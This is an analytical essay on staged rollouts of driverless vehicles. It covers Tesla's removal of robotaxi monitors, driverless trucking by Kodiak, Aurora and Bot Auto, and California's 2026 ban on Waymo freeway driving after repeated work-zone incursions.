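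The evidence for August is better. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* and The Next Web reported the tracker's count of 170 unmonitored Austin rides in 54 different cars over two weeks. Ethan McKanna, who runs the tracker, said that cars previously marked as supervised were now giving rides without a monitor. Riders posted similar accounts. The Next Web said the bollard crash had happened two days earlier, and the crash was in the news on August 18, so the two weeks probably began in early August.

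If the 170 rides were a random sample, fewer than about 2 percent of Austin rides could have had monitors. But users logged their own rides, often in the same cars, so counting the 54 cars is safer, and that puts the limit at about 6 percent. McKanna's summer internship on Tesla's robotaxi team is another reason to treat the count with caution, although the riders' posts provide a partial check.

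Early August is the best estimate for when monitored rides ended in Austin, and September is the latest plausible date. By September, the tracker listed more than 200 Teslas without a safety driver in six cities, and the public had begun riding in Cybercabs. If Tesla used remote supervision, there is no conclusive public evidence of when it ended.

In the bollard crash, at about the same time, a car with no monitor crept toward a row of plastic posts, reversed, crept forward again and drove through them. The posts had stood there since at least February 2024. A monitor with a stop button would have had several seconds to act, unless a remote operator had approved the maneuver. It is not known whether one had.

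### Dallas, Houston and Miami

Tesla began unsupervised rides in other cities before it had finished removing monitors in Austin. Its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists the launch of unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April, about four months before the last monitors seem to have left Austin. It is unclear how much supervised testing came first in either city. In Miami, Tesla's cars ran without monitors from July.

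Tesla said on an earnings call that "rigorous validation" was the limiting factor for expansion, according to a transcript from Equibles, a financial-data site. Its small fleets in Dallas and Houston are consistent with that. Each city still had three cars about a month after launch, and the two had roughly 30 in total by mid-August.

Tesla had planned to expand faster. In January it expected to reach seven metro areas, including Phoenix and Miami, by the end of June, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. In July an analyst asked why the fleet was still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds", and Elluswamy replied that even a few vehicles can cover many miles.

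A few cars in one small area mostly repeat the same streets. Ten cars that each drive 150 miles a day cover 45,000 miles in a month, but they could pass the same difficult junction hundreds of times and never reach another one across town. Starting with three cars does more to limit the harm from a mistake than to help a company find mistakes sooner.

Tesla took a more gradual approach with the Cybercab, a new vehicle. A monitor rode in the passenger seat during tests. Employees took the first rides in August, and the public followed only a few weeks later, in September.

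### Trucks: choosing the first road

Truck developers have one fewer condition to change because their vehicles carry no passengers. Aurora, Bot Auto and Kodiak differ in the road each chose for its first runs with nobody in the cab.

Kodiak first ran trucks with nobody aboard on private roads in the Permian Basin, where few outsiders drive. They have carried sand to oil wells this way since late 2024. On the public highway between Dallas and Houston, where many other people drive, Kodiak's trucks still had an observer in the cab in September 2026.

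On the private roads, a company learns how to dispatch an empty truck, what breaks on rough ground and how to recover a truck that has stopped. It learns little there about merging at 65 mph or stopping on a crowded shoulder. When Kodiak removes its highway observer, its evidence about how the trucks drive will have to come from highway miles.

Aurora began its driverless runs directly on a public highway, on a route it had already tested with safety drivers. It then put its observer in the driver's seat at PACCAR's request. Aurora kept observers aboard when it added night driving in mid-2025, which was cautious even though they had no duty to intervene.

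In July 2026 Aurora switched to a different truck and, at the same time, took the person out of the driver's seat. It had little choice but to combine the two steps, because PACCAR still wanted a person in the trucks it made.

Bot Auto's 231-mile run with a caravan was a much smaller step than the word "launch" suggests. By the rule of three, a failure-free run of that length rules out only failure rates above about one per 77 miles, with 95% confidence. The run showed that the company was willing to try and that the truck could finish one trip. Kodiak's and Aurora's repeated trips are far better evidence, although Kodiak's were on easier roads and most of Aurora's had an observer aboard.

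### Waymo leaves the freeways

By late 2025 Waymo had driven on freeways with employees for almost two years. On November 12 it opened freeway trips around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco to a select group of riders, according to KGO's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). Police1 reported that one new route ran 45 miles from San Francisco to San Jose's airport.

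Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after its cars drove into construction zones on May 18, 2026. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reprinted a passenger's complaint that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. In June the company filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo updated its software, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the restart on July 29.

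It happened again about 14 weeks later, on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11 and announced the decision on November 17. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quoted a spokesman as saying the incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after earlier incidents in May. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt on US 101 and that there was no collision. The DMV was right not to wait for a collision, because people work on foot behind the traffic cones.

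Waymo responded mostly by limiting where it drives. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the company also stopped freeway rides outside California, which the California DMV could not have ordered. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) listed the affected areas as Phoenix, Miami, Austin, Los Angeles County and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo kept providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets without adding anyone to the cars.

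Waymo used more supervision on freeways. Potter reported that it still tests there with trained specialists behind the wheel, which the DMV's order permits because it bars only driverless vehicles. Waymo can therefore keep collecting evidence about work zones with a person ready to steer away from them.

It is unclear whether the narrowing goes far enough, because the cause is not public. Surface streets also have cones and police officers directing traffic, so if the software misreads closures generally, lower speeds reduce the danger without removing it. *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026) notes that higher speeds and the danger of stopping make highways just as demanding as city streets, even though highways are more orderly. A freeway closure may also begin with a long taper of cones that looks different from a blocked city lane, which would be a better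 reason to treat freeways separately.

A large fleet also needs a quick way to pull back, because cars running the same software can make the same mistake one after another, as the three cars on US 101 did. Remote assistants could not have helped unless the cars had sent them a request about the closure.

Before the cars return, the DMV wants proof that they can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. For work zones, the number of closures a car has driven through is a better measure than miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car mishandles fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 passes without an error. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a test car encounters an active closure every 500 miles, that would take 1.5 million miles on the road. Staging closures on a test track would be much quicker, but crews lay out real ones less predictably.

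### Does it help to change one thing at a time?

The argument for changing one condition at a time is that a company knows what to reverse when something goes wrong. If it adds freeways and removes monitors in the same week and the crash rate doubles, it can't easily tell which change was responsible. But making the changes separately adds months of delay, during which the company keeps paying supervisors.

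| Step | What changed together | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix, 2017 to 2020 | Supervision first, then riders | The service kept running and grew |
| Waymo, freeways, 2025 | Road type, for selected riders | Two withdrawals within about a year, with street service continuing |
| Cruise, 2023 | Hours, area, cities and fleet size | A complete stop after one crash |
| Tesla, Austin, January 2026 | Supervision, in a few cars | Monitors returned to nearly all recorded rides |
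| Tesla, Dallas and Houston, 2026 | City and supervision | Slow growth from three cars in each |
| Aurora, July 2026 | Truck and supervision | A small start on a familiar route |

Waymo's record is the best support for changing one condition at a time, but only because it shows that this makes it easier to pull back. Waymo had added freeways as a separate step, so it could stop driving on them and continue everywhere else. Changing one condition did not prevent the failure, even after nearly two years of freeway driving by employees. As more cars made more freeway trips, they probably encountered more closures, including some the software couldn't handle.

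Tesla's January step also fits poorly, because Tesla changed little besides the monitor's position and still reversed the change within days. The storm, the earnings date or an undisclosed problem could explain the reversal better than the number of changes. In Dallas and Houston, Tesla changed two conditions at once and did not reverse them. Its small fleets may have mattered more than the order of the steps, because three cars can cause only limited harm. Small fleets also take longer to encounter rare problems, so the fact that Tesla continued in those cities is weak evidence that the shortcut was safe.

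Six steps are too few to prove much either way. Companies that stage their launches carefully may also build better software, and most of them don't say why they paused. The evidence supports changing conditions one at a time to limit how far a company has to retreat, but it gives little reason to think this finds rare errors earlier.

Testing conditions separately can miss an error that occurs only when two of them are combined. For example, road crews often close freeway lanes at night. A company that tests on freeways by day and on city streets by night could pass both stages without encountering a nighttime freeway closure, then encounter many in its first week of driving on freeways at night. It needs to test freeways at night with a safety driver before it sends out cars without one.
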